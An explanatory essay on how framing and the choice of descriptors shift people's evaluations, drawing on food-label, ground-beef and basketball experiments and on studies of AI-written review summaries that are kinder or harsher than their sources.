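# How AI systems can shift human evaluations through framing and descriptor choice

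## Descriptors, frames and ratings

When an AI system recommends, compares or summarises things, its wording can change how good people judge them to be. Psychologists call this a framing effect and have studied it for about half a century, mostly with texts they wrote themselves. AI systems now write much of the text that people read before they choose, and they can word the same option differently for different readers. This raises the practical question of how far ratings move, and the ethical question of whether the movement weakens people's decision autonomy. Decision autonomy is people's capacity to decide by their own values and reasons, through a process they would accept if they understood it.

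A hypothetical hotel stands on a busy street a few minutes' walk from the main square, and its ground-floor bars stay open until 2 a.m. A travel assistant describes it to one user as "lively and central" and to another as "noisy but central". Both descriptions are accurate, but the first user will probably think better of the hotel than the second. Neither user has seen the hotel or knows that the other got a different description.

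A *descriptor* is a word or short phrase that characterises an option or one of its attributes, such as "lively", "noisy", "central", or "75% lean" on a packet of minced beef. "Lively" and "noisy" are also *evaluative descriptors* because they convey a judgment as well as a fact. Both describe sound, but "lively" is favourable and "noisy" is unfavourable. *Valence* is this favourable or unfavourable direction of a word or judgment. An *evaluation* is a person's judgment of how good an option is, which researchers observe as a rating, a stated intention or a choice.

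The travel assistant is a *recommender*, which here means any AI system that proposes, ranks, compares or describes options for a person. If it regularly uses kinder wording for some hotels than for comparable ones, or kinder wording than the guest reviews it draws on, its output has a *slant*. A single kind word, such as "lively", is not enough to establish a slant.

### What a recommender can vary

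The assistant can change its description of the hotel without changing any facts. The mildest way is *equivalence framing*, which presents the same fact in logically equivalent words. "80% of guests slept well" and "20% of guests did not sleep well" contain the same information, so a reader who did the subtraction would seem to have no reason to rate the hotel differently.

*Emphasis framing* changes an evaluation by stressing some true attributes over others. The assistant might open with the walk to the square and mention the bars last, or leave them out. The political communication scholar Robert Entman was describing this kind of framing when he defined framing as a matter of selection and salience. *The Psychology of Framing*, a review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), quotes his definition. Here the two readers receive different information, or the same information in a different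 order, so it is not surprising that they form different opinions.

Evaluative words add a judgment that the facts alone do not contain. "Lively" and "noisy" describe different properties, since a pneumatic drill makes a street noisy but not lively. In an experiment by Rucker and colleagues, which Flusberg and colleagues describe, American participants read one of five labels for people living in the United States without authorisation and then rated their feelings on a scale from very cold to very warm. Those who read "undocumented aliens" reported colder feelings than those who read "undocumented immigrants".

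Ordinary descriptions combine descriptors, frames and ratings. An assistant that calls a place "noisy but central" has chosen to mention the sound and judged it negatively, and the "but" presents the location as compensation. The assistant cannot avoid framing because, as Flusberg and colleagues point out, every message has to take one form and not another. Even a bare decibel figure would be a choice, and a rather odd one for most travellers.

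### Three effects under one name

Studies of positive and negative wording once seemed to contradict each other. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that researchers were using one name for several different operations, and sorted the experiments by what the wording acts on.

*Risky-choice framing* affects a person's willingness to take a risk. The classic case is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, in which 600 people face death and the participant picks a programme. When the certain option "saves 200 lives", 72% of participants choose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option is described as 400 people dying, most participants prefer the gamble, including 78% of 155 participants in the version that FORRT's *Framing Effect* recounts. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option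 Descriptions*, which tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people, notes that the pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each option's description gives the positive half of the outcome, the negative half or both.

*Attribute framing* affects how people evaluate a characteristic of an object or event. It is the closest match to a hotel listing because it involves only an object and a description, with no gamble. People usually rate the object higher when the wording is positive.

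*Goal framing* affects how persuasive a message is when it urges someone to act. Donovan and Jalleh (1999), in *Positively versus Negatively Framed Product Attributes*, give the example of two leaflets about a cholesterol test. One says that taking the test lets people assess their risk of heart disease, and the other says that skipping it denies them that assessment. In their survey of health messages, the negative version often did better, though the results were mixed. An assistant uses a goal frame when it urges a user to book tonight and mentions that they will lose the free breakfast if they wait.

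This sorting helps predict how an assistant's wording will affect users. A positive word tends to raise a user's rating of a hotel, but it may be less effective than a negative one at getting the user to act.

### The ground-beef experiments

The best-known demonstration of attribute framing, *Associative effects of information framing* (Levin, 1987), found that people had more favourable associations with buying ground beef when the description gave the percentage lean than when it gave the percentage fat. The scales ran from good to bad taste, lean to fat, high to low quality, and greaseless to greasy.

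Those participants judged only a label, but in 1988 Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, let consumers taste the meat. Consumers rated several qualities of beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", and they again gave better ratings to the beef labelled lean. Tasting narrowed the gap between the labels but did not close it.

Further details of the design come from second-hand sources. Coglode, a website of behavioural-science summaries, reports 96 participants, half for each label. The blog Research Outside the Box (2010) adds that it made no difference whether people learned the label before or after the bite. That claim needs some caution, because order mattered in a later experiment with beer. In *Try it, you'll like it* (2006), pub patrons compared ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Those who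 never learned about the vinegar liked the doctored beer more than those who did, and among the informed patrons it mattered substantially whether they heard before or after drinking. Hotel guests nearly always read the description before they stay, like the patrons who heard before drinking.

Levin and Gaeth explained the shrinking gap with an averaging model, in which a person's rating is a weighted mean of the pieces of information at hand:

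rating = (w₁ × label + w₂ × taste) / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose that on a seven-point scale the lean label is worth 5 and the fat label 3, that the meat tastes like a 4 to everybody, and that taste counts twice as much as the label. Before tasting, the two groups give ratings of 5 and 3. After tasting, they give (5 + 2 × 4) / 3 and (3 + 2 × 4) / 3, or about 4.3 and 3.7, so the gap shrinks from two points to two thirds of a point. If people added their impressions instead of averaging them, the taste would raise both ratings equally and the gap would stay at two points. On this model, wording has the most influence on people who have little other information, such as someone reading about a hotel in a city they have never visited.

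Donovan and Jalleh repeated the label-only version with students on a university campus and added a third label, "75% fat free". Each student saw one label, and the analysis included 138 students. On the five-point scales, a lower number is a better rating.

| Average rating (1 best, 5 worst) | "75% lean" | "75% fat free" | "25% fat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 2.27 | 2.47 | 3.05 |
| Quality | 2.58 | 2.67 | 3.42 |
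| Greasiness | 2.80 | 2.65 | 3.51 |
| Lean or fat | 2.52 | 2.46 | 3.50 |
| Likelihood of buying | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.70 |

Ratings for "75% lean" and "25% fat" differ by 0.7 to 1 point on every row, a large gap on a scale that spans only four points. The two 75% labels did not differ significantly on any row.

Strictly, though, the labels may not be equivalent. In a follow-up with 45 students, 11 thought that the "75% lean" beef contained less than 25% fat, and only one thought so of the "25% fat" beef. Many students assumed that mince contains things other than meat and fat, in which case "75% lean" leaves the amount of fat open. Donovan and Jalleh conclude that the famous result is probably not a pure framing effect, and that is a fair criticism. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, however. When the 45 students saw all three labels side by side, half of them remarked without prompting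 that the fat content was the same, and still nobody chose the "25% fat" packet. One commented, "I know they're the same, but I wouldn't buy the 25% fat one". (If the packets really are the same, of course, indulging that preference costs nothing.)

The size of the effect also depended on how much the reader cared about fat. Donovan and Jalleh had asked the students in the main study how concerned they were about fat in their food. They expected the more concerned students to work out the other percentage and so be less affected by the label, but those students were affected more. Among the 89 more concerned students, the average taste rating was 2.33 under the two 75% labels and 3.49 under "25% fat"; among the 49 less concerned, it was 2.48 under both. *Framing Effects with Differential Impact* (Braun, Gaeth and Levin, 1997) found something similar in a taste test of chocolate in realistic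 packaging, labelled "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only the women, for whom fat content was especially salient. By the same logic, "noisy" should put off a light sleeper far more than a heavy one, so caring about an attribute does little to protect people from the way an assistant words it.

### Preferences that people build on the spot

People mostly don't have finished ratings of hotels in memory. They form many preferences when someone asks for them, using whatever is at hand, including the words of the question. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*. A descriptor can therefore influence a rating in ways other than supplying missing facts.

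*Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* (Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to recommenders. It breaks one common way of choosing into attributes, levels and values. For the hotel, the attribute might be sound at night, the level is bars that stay open until two, and the value is how good or bad that is for this particular traveller. The level is a fact about the building, but the traveller has to work out the value. Jameson and colleagues observe that people often start without stable criteria and develop them while choosing. Calling the hotel "lively" gives the traveller a ready-made value during that process.

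A recommender can also supply the criteria for a choice. Jameson and colleagues imagine one that advises a tourist buying a French-English dictionary to look for at least 30,000 entries. The travel assistant does much the same if it says that location matters more than quiet on a weekend trip, a remark that favours this hotel without describing it.

The wording of a question can shift even answers about matters of fact. Flusberg and colleagues cite research in which people asked how short a film was gave lower estimates of its running time than people asked how long it was. They had seen the film but didn't know its running time, so they had to estimate it, and the adjective influenced their estimate.

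Some preferences are more stable. A guest who stayed at the hotel last year can draw on memory, and a traveller who never sleeps above a bar needs to know only whether the hotel is above one. Both construct less of their preference on the spot, so the assistant's adjective should influence them less, much as the beef's label had less influence on people who had tasted it.

### Where AI systems choose the words

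Older booking sites ranked hotels and displayed text that the hotels and their guests had written. Newer systems write text of their own, such as the explanation attached to a recommendation ("chosen for you because it is lively and central"). Jameson and colleagues see such explanations as a way of leaving the decision with the user, who can follow the advice, depart from it in part, or reject it. The user therefore decides whether to trust the advice partly on the basis of how the explanation is worded.

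AI systems also choose descriptors when they summarize reviews. Some guests write that a hotel's street has a great atmosphere and others that they lay awake until three, and a system that condenses 400 such reviews into two sentences has to settle on a word. Product comparisons leave even less room. When a table gives each hotel a single cell for "surroundings", the cell can fit "lively" or "noisy" but hardly both.

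Users also ask for advice in chat, such as whether the hotel would suit their parents. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, distinguish a pull mode, in which the user looks for information, from a push mode, in which the system recommends something unprompted. Conversational assistants mix the two in one session. A user who asks a factual question about the street gets a fact, an adjective and a suggestion in the same paragraph, without any clear separation.

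In all these places the writer is usually a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. They then adjust it to favour the kinds of answer people rate highly. The model describes the hotel by picking a likely next fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Whether it writes "lively" or "noisy" depends on the user's request, any instructions and reviews in its input, the tendencies it learned in training and, often, some chance.

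## How a word changes the rating of an option

A traveller who reads "lively" may rate the hotel higher than one who reads "noisy" for several reasons, and the rating alone does not reveal which. A small model helps to keep the reasons apart. It treats a rating R as a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

Each vᵢ is the value the traveller gives the hotel on one attribute, here from 0 to 10, and each wᵢ is the weight of that attribute in the overall judgment. The weights add up to 1. Levin and Gaeth's averaging model has the same form, but its weights apply to sources of information (a label and a taste) rather than attributes.

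Suppose a traveller reads "noisy but central" and gives the hotel 8 for location, 4 for quiet and 6 for price. If she weights these scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, her rating is 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8.

### Three routes from 5.8 to 6.6

A different word can change a score. If the assistant writes "lively", the traveller may picture music and conversation instead of traffic, and raise her score for quiet from 4 to 6. Her overall rating becomes 2.4 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.6.

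The assistant can also still call the street "noisy" but stress the location. Her three values then stay the same, but the weights may change to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which makes her rating 6.6 again (4.0 + 0.8 + 1.8).

Or her opinion of the hotel may stay the same, and she only uses the rating scale differently. "Lively" might make her think of party hostels, and she gives the hotel a 6.6 compared with those, though she is no keener to stay there than when she gave it a 5.8.

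A researcher needs more than the overall rating to tell the routes apart. Adding a second hotel helps. This one is quieter and further out, and scores 5 for location, 8 for quiet and 5 for price. With the original weights, its overall rating is 6.2, so the traveller who read "noisy" would book it.

| | Value of quiet changes | Weights change | Only scale use changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of quiet at the first hotel | 6 | 4 | 4 |
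| Points of price worth one point of quiet | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Real judgment of the first hotel | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Real judgment of the quieter hotel | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Hotel she books | First | First | Quieter |

Ratings of each attribute show whether a value has changed. This evidence is imperfect because these ratings also use scales, and because a favourable word can affect the ratings of attributes it doesn't describe. Trade-offs, such as how much more the traveller would pay for a quieter room, show whether the weights have changed. Choices with real stakes show whether anything besides the use of the scale has changed, since someone who has to sleep in the hotel has a reason to act on her real opinion.

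Emphasis also changes the ratings of hotels the assistant has not written about. The traveller applies the new weights to every hotel they go on to consider, so the quieter hotel in the table drops from 6.2 to 5.6. Using a kinder adjective for the first hotel leaves the quieter one at 6.2.

### Associations and attention

Psychologists disagree about how wording changes values and weights. Levin attributed the effect to association, with "lean" making people think of pleasant things and "fat" of unpleasant ones. This would explain why the label also changed how people rated the beef's taste. In the model, it means that one word can raise several values at once.

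A rival account, *query theory*, is based on attention and memory. It holds that people form a judgment by asking themselves questions, such as what is good about the hotel and what is bad about it, and that the first question brings more to mind than the later one. "Lively" leads the traveller to look for good points first. Fewer bad points then come to mind, which shifts the evidence she considers in the hotel's favour.

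*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines the results of 27 papers. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within a group; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The frame changed the order of people's thoughts by d = 0.34, and the order and content of those thoughts accounted for part of the frame's effect on choice. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that manipulated the order directly, in which the frame's effect on choice fell from 0.92 to 0.39. This suggests that the order of thoughts matters, but it doesn't explain the remaining 0.39. The papers studied risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and decisions with several attributes, which are quite different from rating a single described hotel.

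### What a choice of words gives away

Both accounts treat framing effects as errors, because "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef. A third account does not, because people judge a level against a *reference point*, such as what is normal or what they expected, and a speaker's wording often contains a clue to that point.

In a 2003 study by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup filled to the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had been full. By the same logic, a butcher who advertises "75% lean" suggests that ordinary mince is fattier, and a friend who calls a hotel noisy suggests that it is noisier than most.

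Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that people who respond differently to logically equivalent frames are not necessarily irrational. They call two frames *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Logically equivalent frames may not be information equivalent. If the speaker's choice of frame "leaks" relevant information, listeners who hear different frames learn different things and can reasonably reach different judgments.

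A speaker's choice of words can reveal their attitude as well as their reference point. Sher and McKenzie found that people were more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate when the team was obviously inept than when it was excellent. In an earlier experiment by Duchon and colleagues, participants gave less money to a team when the description counted its unsuccessful projects rather than its successful ones. On this account, the participants took the wording as something like a hint that the speaker thought poorly of the team.

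These findings show that listeners can draw such inferences, but not that the inferences change ratings. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, with 414 students. Each student imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and read about a high-school player with a "quite unusual" record. Some read that he made 40% of his shots, others that he missed 60%. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read "made" valued him at 4.93 on average and those who read "missed" at 3.42.

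Other students read the same two descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs instead of rating this one. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. Leong and colleagues then gave each estimate to another student, who read about the player in both wordings ("made 40% of his shots and missed 60%"). These students' ratings still differed in the same direction, averaging 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed".

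So the inference alone is enough to produce a framing effect. It produced a gap of about one point, compared with one and a half for the ordinary frames. Associations or attention could account for the rest, although the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The evidence that the frame changed the estimates was also rather fragile. Leong and colleagues had excluded eight students who repeated the player's own figure as typical, and with those eight included, the difference between the estimates was no longer significant at the usual level.

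### Whether the listener is being reasonable

Under the leakage account, the listener's response is reasonable only if the speaker's wording varies with some fact that matters to the listener, the listener does not already know that fact, and the rating changes in proportion to what the wording reveals.

A calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that half the streets around the square are pleasant at night and half are not. Guests who stayed on a pleasant street call it "lively" 80% of the time, and guests who stayed on an unpleasant one do so 30% of the time. For a reader who sees "lively", the probability that the street is pleasant is

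(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The reader began at 50%, so the word is evidence that the street is pleasant, and she should rate the hotel higher. If an assistant instead writes "lively" for 80% of pleasant streets and 80% of unpleasant ones, the same formula gives 50%, and the word should not change her view of the street. If she interprets the word as she would coming from a guest, she ends up at 73% without good reason.

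Framing experiments already resemble the second case. Leong and colleagues randomly assigned students to read "made" or "missed", so the wording carried no information about typical players. The students could not know this, and a habit that serves them well with ordinary speakers misled them. Whether to call this irrational is partly a matter of taste, but an assistant whose adjectives don't depend on what the hotels are like would put its users in the same position, and nobody would debrief them afterwards as they would in a laboratory.

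A language model's choice of words can carry information. The model learned from text in which people tended to write "lively" about places they liked, and some of that pattern may survive in its output. If it is summarizing reviews and uses "lively" only where most guests enjoyed the street, the word conveys their opinion more or less intact. It can't convey the assistant's own experience of the hotel, as a friend's "lively" can, because the assistant has never stayed there. The user sees the same word even when the model took it from her own request for "a fun weekend", in which case it gives her no information about the street.

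Leaked information may sometimes be part of what the words mean. In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher (2020) uses attribute framing to examine the boundary between what a sentence means and what hearers infer from someone's decision to use it. The boundary matters because if "75% lean" partly means "leaner than usual", a system that applies it to ordinary mince has misdescribed the mince, however it chose those words.

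Readers can also notice an implication and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report saying that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which implicitly makes boys the standard, and the other reversed the order. Participants then chose which sex was naturally better at maths, and a larger share chose boys when boys were the standard.

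Most participants (71%) said the crucial sentences influenced their judgment, and these people were less affected than the rest. Among them, 51% chose boys when boys were the standard and 29% did when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%. People who did better on a separate test of reading between the lines were more likely to choose the group that served as the standard, as the leakage account predicts.

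In another experiment, Holmes and colleagues used groups without stereotypes, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, and participants who cited the sentences no longer showed a smaller effect. People seem to discount an implication when they have a reason to object to it, and a traveller has little reason to object to "lively". None of these experiments told participants that an AI system had chosen the words, so we don't yet know how far people discount a machine's adjectives.

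### Vegetables, café menus and wine

Studies of food labels come closer to what an assistant does because they use evaluative descriptors similar to "lively". Several of them measured what people took or ate.

Turnwald, Boles and Crum (2017), in *Association Between Indulgent Descriptions and Vegetable Consumption*, changed the labels on vegetables in a large Stanford dining hall over 46 days without changing the food. The same green beans might be labeled "green beans" (basic), "light 'n' low-carb green beans and shallots" (restrictive), "healthy energy-boosting green beans and shallots" (positive health), or "sweet sizzlin' green beans and crispy shallots" (indulgent). Diners chose vegetables with indulgent labels 25% more often than those with basic labels, 35% more often than those with positive health labels, and 41% more often than those with restrictive labels, according to Stanford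 News' *Decadent-sounding descriptions could lead to higher consumption of vegetables, Stanford research finds* (2017).

This study covered a single dining hall, and a published reply, *Selection Does Not Equate Consumption* (2017), objected that people may take vegetables and leave them on the plate. A larger trial, *Increasing Vegetable Intake by Emphasizing Tasty and Enjoyable Attributes* (2019), answered both points. Turnwald, Bertoldo and colleagues preregistered the trial, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, and randomly assigned labels to days in dining halls at five American universities. The trial covered 185 days, 71 dishes and 137,842 decisions by diners.

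Labels that stressed taste increased vegetable selection by 29% compared with health labels and by 14% compared with basic ones. This replicated the 2017 result, though the advantage over basic labels was a little over half as large. At one university, researchers dressed as dining-hall staff scraped and weighed the leftovers. Diners there ate 39% more vegetables when the labels stressed taste than when they stressed health, and threw away about the same amount.

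In an online follow-up with 147 people, taste labels raised the expected deliciousness of a dish by 0.46 points on a five-point scale compared with basic labels, which is a change in a value in the weighted-sum model. They also moved people's stated reason for choosing the dish 0.81 points, on another five-point scale, away from health and towards a tasty experience, which looks like a change in weights. Expected taste statistically accounted for practically all of the labels' effect on how likely people said they were to choose a dish. But the same people gave all these ratings one after another, so a shift in how they used the scales could have made their answers correlate. The dining-hall results are better evidence against that explanation, because using a rating scale differently wouldn't change whether people take green beans.

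In another follow-up, with 67 people, labels that combined a specific flavour with a promise of enjoyment did better than vague praise such as "Absolutely Awesome Zucchini", fancy names such as "Ambrosial Zucchini a l'Italienne", and bare lists of ingredients. Pleasant associations probably don't explain the whole difference, because "awesome" has them too. The better labels also told people something about the dish, or seemed to. For the hotel, this suggests that "lively, with live music on the square" would raise its rating more than "wonderful".

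One of the five universities showed no benefit from the labels. Turnwald and colleagues think the food was the reason. Its recipes had the lowest taste ratings of the five, yet online participants who had never eaten there found its labels as appealing as the others. Regular diners presumably knew that the food didn't taste as good as the labels suggested. But this university also counted pans of vegetables instead of people, and this cruder measurement may have hidden some effect.

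Results outside American universities are less consistent. In *Appealing dish names to nudge diners to more sustainable food choices*, Gavrieli, Attwood and colleagues renamed twelve plant-rich dishes in free workplace cafeterias in Chicago, Sydney, São Paulo and Singapore. Compared with each dish's first appearance, diners took 54.5% more per plate when dishes had appealing names and 10.6% more when they had basic ones. The difference in grams was much smaller. Diners took 27.6 grams per plate with appealing names and 25.8 with basic ones, a 7% difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the percentage gain came from Chicago dishes that hardly anyone had been eating. For example, the amount of one tomato soup taken rose from 5.4 to 12.9 grams per plate when it was renamed "Provencal Slow-Roasted Herbal Tomato Soup".

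The effect was significant in Chicago and Sydney, where most employees were native English speakers, and absent in the other two cities. Some dishes did worse under their new names. In São Paulo, people took 31% less taro when the menu called it "Herb Roasted Tropical Potatoes".

Some of these names also change the information customers get. "Nonna's Garden Ragout" omits the eggplant and chickpeas that the basic name listed. The World Resources Institute's *The Language of Sustainable Diets* reports that, in a field experiment in a British café chain, sales of vegetarian dishes rose significantly after names like "Cumberland-spiced" replaced names like "Meat-free". The new names added information about the spicing but removed the fact that the dishes had no meat, which customers might have used.

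Wine is a harder test of a description's influence because people can also taste the wine. In *"I like the sound of that!" Wine descriptions influence consumers' expectations* (2017), Danner, Johnson and colleagues gave three wines to 126 regular drinkers of white wine. According to Popular Science's *Fancy wine descriptions can make you feel more emotional when you drink*, participants tasted the wines with no information, with a basic description ("passionfruit aromas"), and with an elaborate one that added details of the winery and words such as "delicate" and "intoxicating". The elaborate descriptions made people like the wine more and raised the price they were willing to pay.

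The descriptions still had an effect when people tasted the wine, but the elaborate one contained more information as well as warmer language, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the adjectives. The study also suggests that overselling is risky. According to the University of Adelaide's *Wine descriptions make us more emotional about wine*, people felt far more positive emotions when the wine matched the expectations set by the description than when it fell short.

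The choice between equivalent wordings can also affect what people experience. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews research on *nocebo* effects, the symptoms that people get because they expect them. In one experiment, patients with heart or lung disease received information about a flu vaccine. Three days later, those who had read that 60% of people will not get a sore arm reported fewer side effects and had missed less work than those who had read that 40% will. In another, healthy volunteers took placebo tablets. Positive wording reduced the number of people who reported any side effect, but not the number or severity of side effects among those who did.

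### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

McDonald (2021), a meta-analysis, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on how moral judgments differ when the same facts are worded positively or negatively. The average effect was d = 0.50 when different people read the two versions. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had read the positive version would give the more favourable judgment about 64% of the time. McDonald also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect, which usually makes such averages too high.

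Judgments about food are more like hotel ratings than moral judgments are, and a meta-analysis of food studies by Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues also found that attributes worded as gains produced better attitudes and stronger intentions than attributes worded as losses. However, an average like McDonald's describes typical experimental materials, and the effect depends heavily on what the reader already knows.

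In Leong and colleagues' second experiment, the wording of a statistic had less effect on people who knew more about the NBA, the American professional basketball league. The 364 participants, many of them recruited as NBA fans, rated a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, and later took a six-question quiz on the league. The estimated difference in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points out of 10 among people who got every question wrong, and 0.56 among those who got every question right. Serious fans know that 60% is poor (only six of 122 players in that season's statistics did worse), so they didn't need to infer a standard from the wording.

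The same people also rated a medical treatment described with either an 85% survival rate or a 15% death rate. Ratings differed by about 2.4 points between the two descriptions, regardless of how much people knew about basketball. The fans' protection on the basketball question therefore came from knowing the particular attribute, not from reading more carefully. However, in an additional analysis, the pattern held among women, while men showed no framing effect on the basketball question regardless of how much they knew about the sport.

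This protection is narrow. Leong and colleagues point to older studies in which even physicians responded to the framing of treatment outcomes, and suggest that the sparse scenarios gave the physicians little chance to use what they knew. A frequent traveller may know what 65 decibels at midnight sounds like but not what is normal for this part of town. Direct experience supplies that knowledge, which may be why tasting narrowed the gap between the beef labels and why good labels didn't help bad vegetables.

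Showing every reader both frames removes the difference in wording between them, but it doesn't guarantee a neutral rating. In the first basketball experiment, students who read both "made 40%" and "missed 60%" gave the player about 5 on average, almost the same as those who read only "made" and well above the 3.42 from those who read only "missed". They also had an estimate of typical performance, which may explain part of this, but Kreiner and Gamliel had also found in 2016 that double frames lead to fairly favourable evaluations. If an assistant writes "80% of guests slept well and 20% did not", its readers may still give a rating close to the one they would have given after reading only "80% slept well".

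## Unintended slant in summaries, explanations and advice

In the studies of vegetables and wine, someone chose appealing words on purpose, but an AI assistant can raise or lower readers' ratings of a hotel without anyone intending it. If its summary of guest reviews is more positive than the reviews themselves, the hotel benefits, even though neither its owner nor the assistant's developer asked for that. The assistant's advice can also vary with how a traveller phrases her question. The harm from unintended slant depends on how often it occurs and how far readers accept it.

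### How often a summary changes the framing

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a *framing change* whenever a summary's label differed from its source's.

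Three of the models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, while Phi-3-mini, a small model, changed 34.5%. Rates for the interviews varied less, from 21.9% to 26.2%. Adding up Alessa and colleagues' figures for each direction of change gives the number of summaries that were more positive than the source and the number that were more negative.

| Share of summaries | Reviews: kinder | Reviews: harsher | Interviews: kinder | Interviews: harsher |
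|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Changes in tone that go both ways equally often aren't a slant. On reviews, the changes by GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models nearly cancel out, but Phi-3-mini is slanted towards harshness, making reviews harsher more than twice as often as kinder. On interviews, all four models made the tone kinder more often than harsher, mostly by turning negative texts into neutral summaries. Even when the changes cancel out on average, someone who reads a single hotel summary still gets any error in it.

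About two thirds or more of the changes to reviews ended at "neutral". The most common change was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise. This may be partly because there was more praise than criticism to lose, if most of the reviews were positive to begin with, as Amazon reviews usually are. Writing with a model's help may also move people towards neutral positions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a language model raised the share who took a neutral position by 68.9%. The comparison is loose because the participants were writing their own essays rather than summaries.

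The four models are old. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), a revised version of the study, added two newer models, which did no better. Qwen3-4B changed the framing of 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Gemma-3-27B changed 26.5% and 41.9%. The average rate across all six models and both kinds of text is 26.4% in the published version, up from 21.9% in the first. Neither added model was among the strongest available, so these figures don't show how the best models of 2026 would do.

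The newer models' summaries also favored the opening of a text more. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and scored how similar the summary was to each third. On reviews, the original models' summaries were clearly closer to the first third than to the middle in 5% to 8% of cases, compared with 20% for Qwen3-4B and 24% for Gemma-3-27B. This is emphasis framing, and it can slant a summary even when the model uses no positive adjectives. If a guest's review starts with the walk to the square and only later gets to the bars, such a summary would make her sound happier than she was.

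### How much to trust the count

GPT-4o-mini's errors could look like framing changes. When Alessa and colleagues checked it on 500 Amazon reviews, its judgment matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it errs on 8% of sources and, independently, on 8% of summaries, it would give a perfectly faithful summary a different label from its source about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.147), as often as three of the models appeared to change a review's framing.

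The real error is probably smaller. A review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way, and some of the 8% may be reviews whose star ratings didn't match their text. Still, the low rates are weak evidence that the models distorted anything. The higher rates for Phi-3-mini and the newer models are harder to attribute to labeling error.

One of the study's examples shows how much a finding of framing change depends on the labels. A customer praises a tablet's price, apps and wallpapers, then complains about the storage, speakers and battery, and finally says she is disappointed and will return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customization and the apps, lists the faults and says she is returning the tablet. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, so this counts as a framing change. But a shopper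 who read only the summary would get a fairly accurate idea of what the customer thought.

A peer reviewer of the study objected more broadly that summarizing always means choosing what to stress, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can say whether the models do it badly. Alessa and colleagues answered that a summary of a product review should keep the customer's judgment, whoever writes it, and that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers are not an option. The first answer is convincing for reviews but less so for interviews, where, as the editor handling the paper remarked, there would be no point in summarizing if all parts were equally important. The missing comparison still matters, because if people also changed the framing of a quarter of reviews, replacing the model with a person would not help.

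Alessa and colleagues also chose unusually long reviews, averaging about 2,200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and each summary covered a single review. Summarizing many short reviews at once, as a booking site does, is a different task.

### Kinder summaries of worse hotels

TripAdvisor's AI summaries are much closer to what the travel assistant does. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 guest reviews from the year before. Every text was scored with VADER, an automated tool that rates sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

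The gap was widest for hotels with few reviews and for hotels with low ratings, where it reached about 0.45. Low-rated hotels therefore gained more than high-rated ones, and hotels looked more alike in the summaries than in the reviews. If the hotel on the busy street has 30 reviews and an average of three stars, its summary is likely to make it sound better than its reviews do.

The comparison exaggerates the softening, though, because it measures one text's score against the average of many. If four of five guests write reviews that score 0.94 and the fifth writes one that scores −0.21, the average is 0.71. A summary that reported the majority's view in the majority's own language would score 0.94, which is 0.23 above the average, even if the model had softened nothing. Leaving out the fifth guest's complaint would also be a distortion, but the remedy would be to mention it, not to make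 the whole summary less positive.

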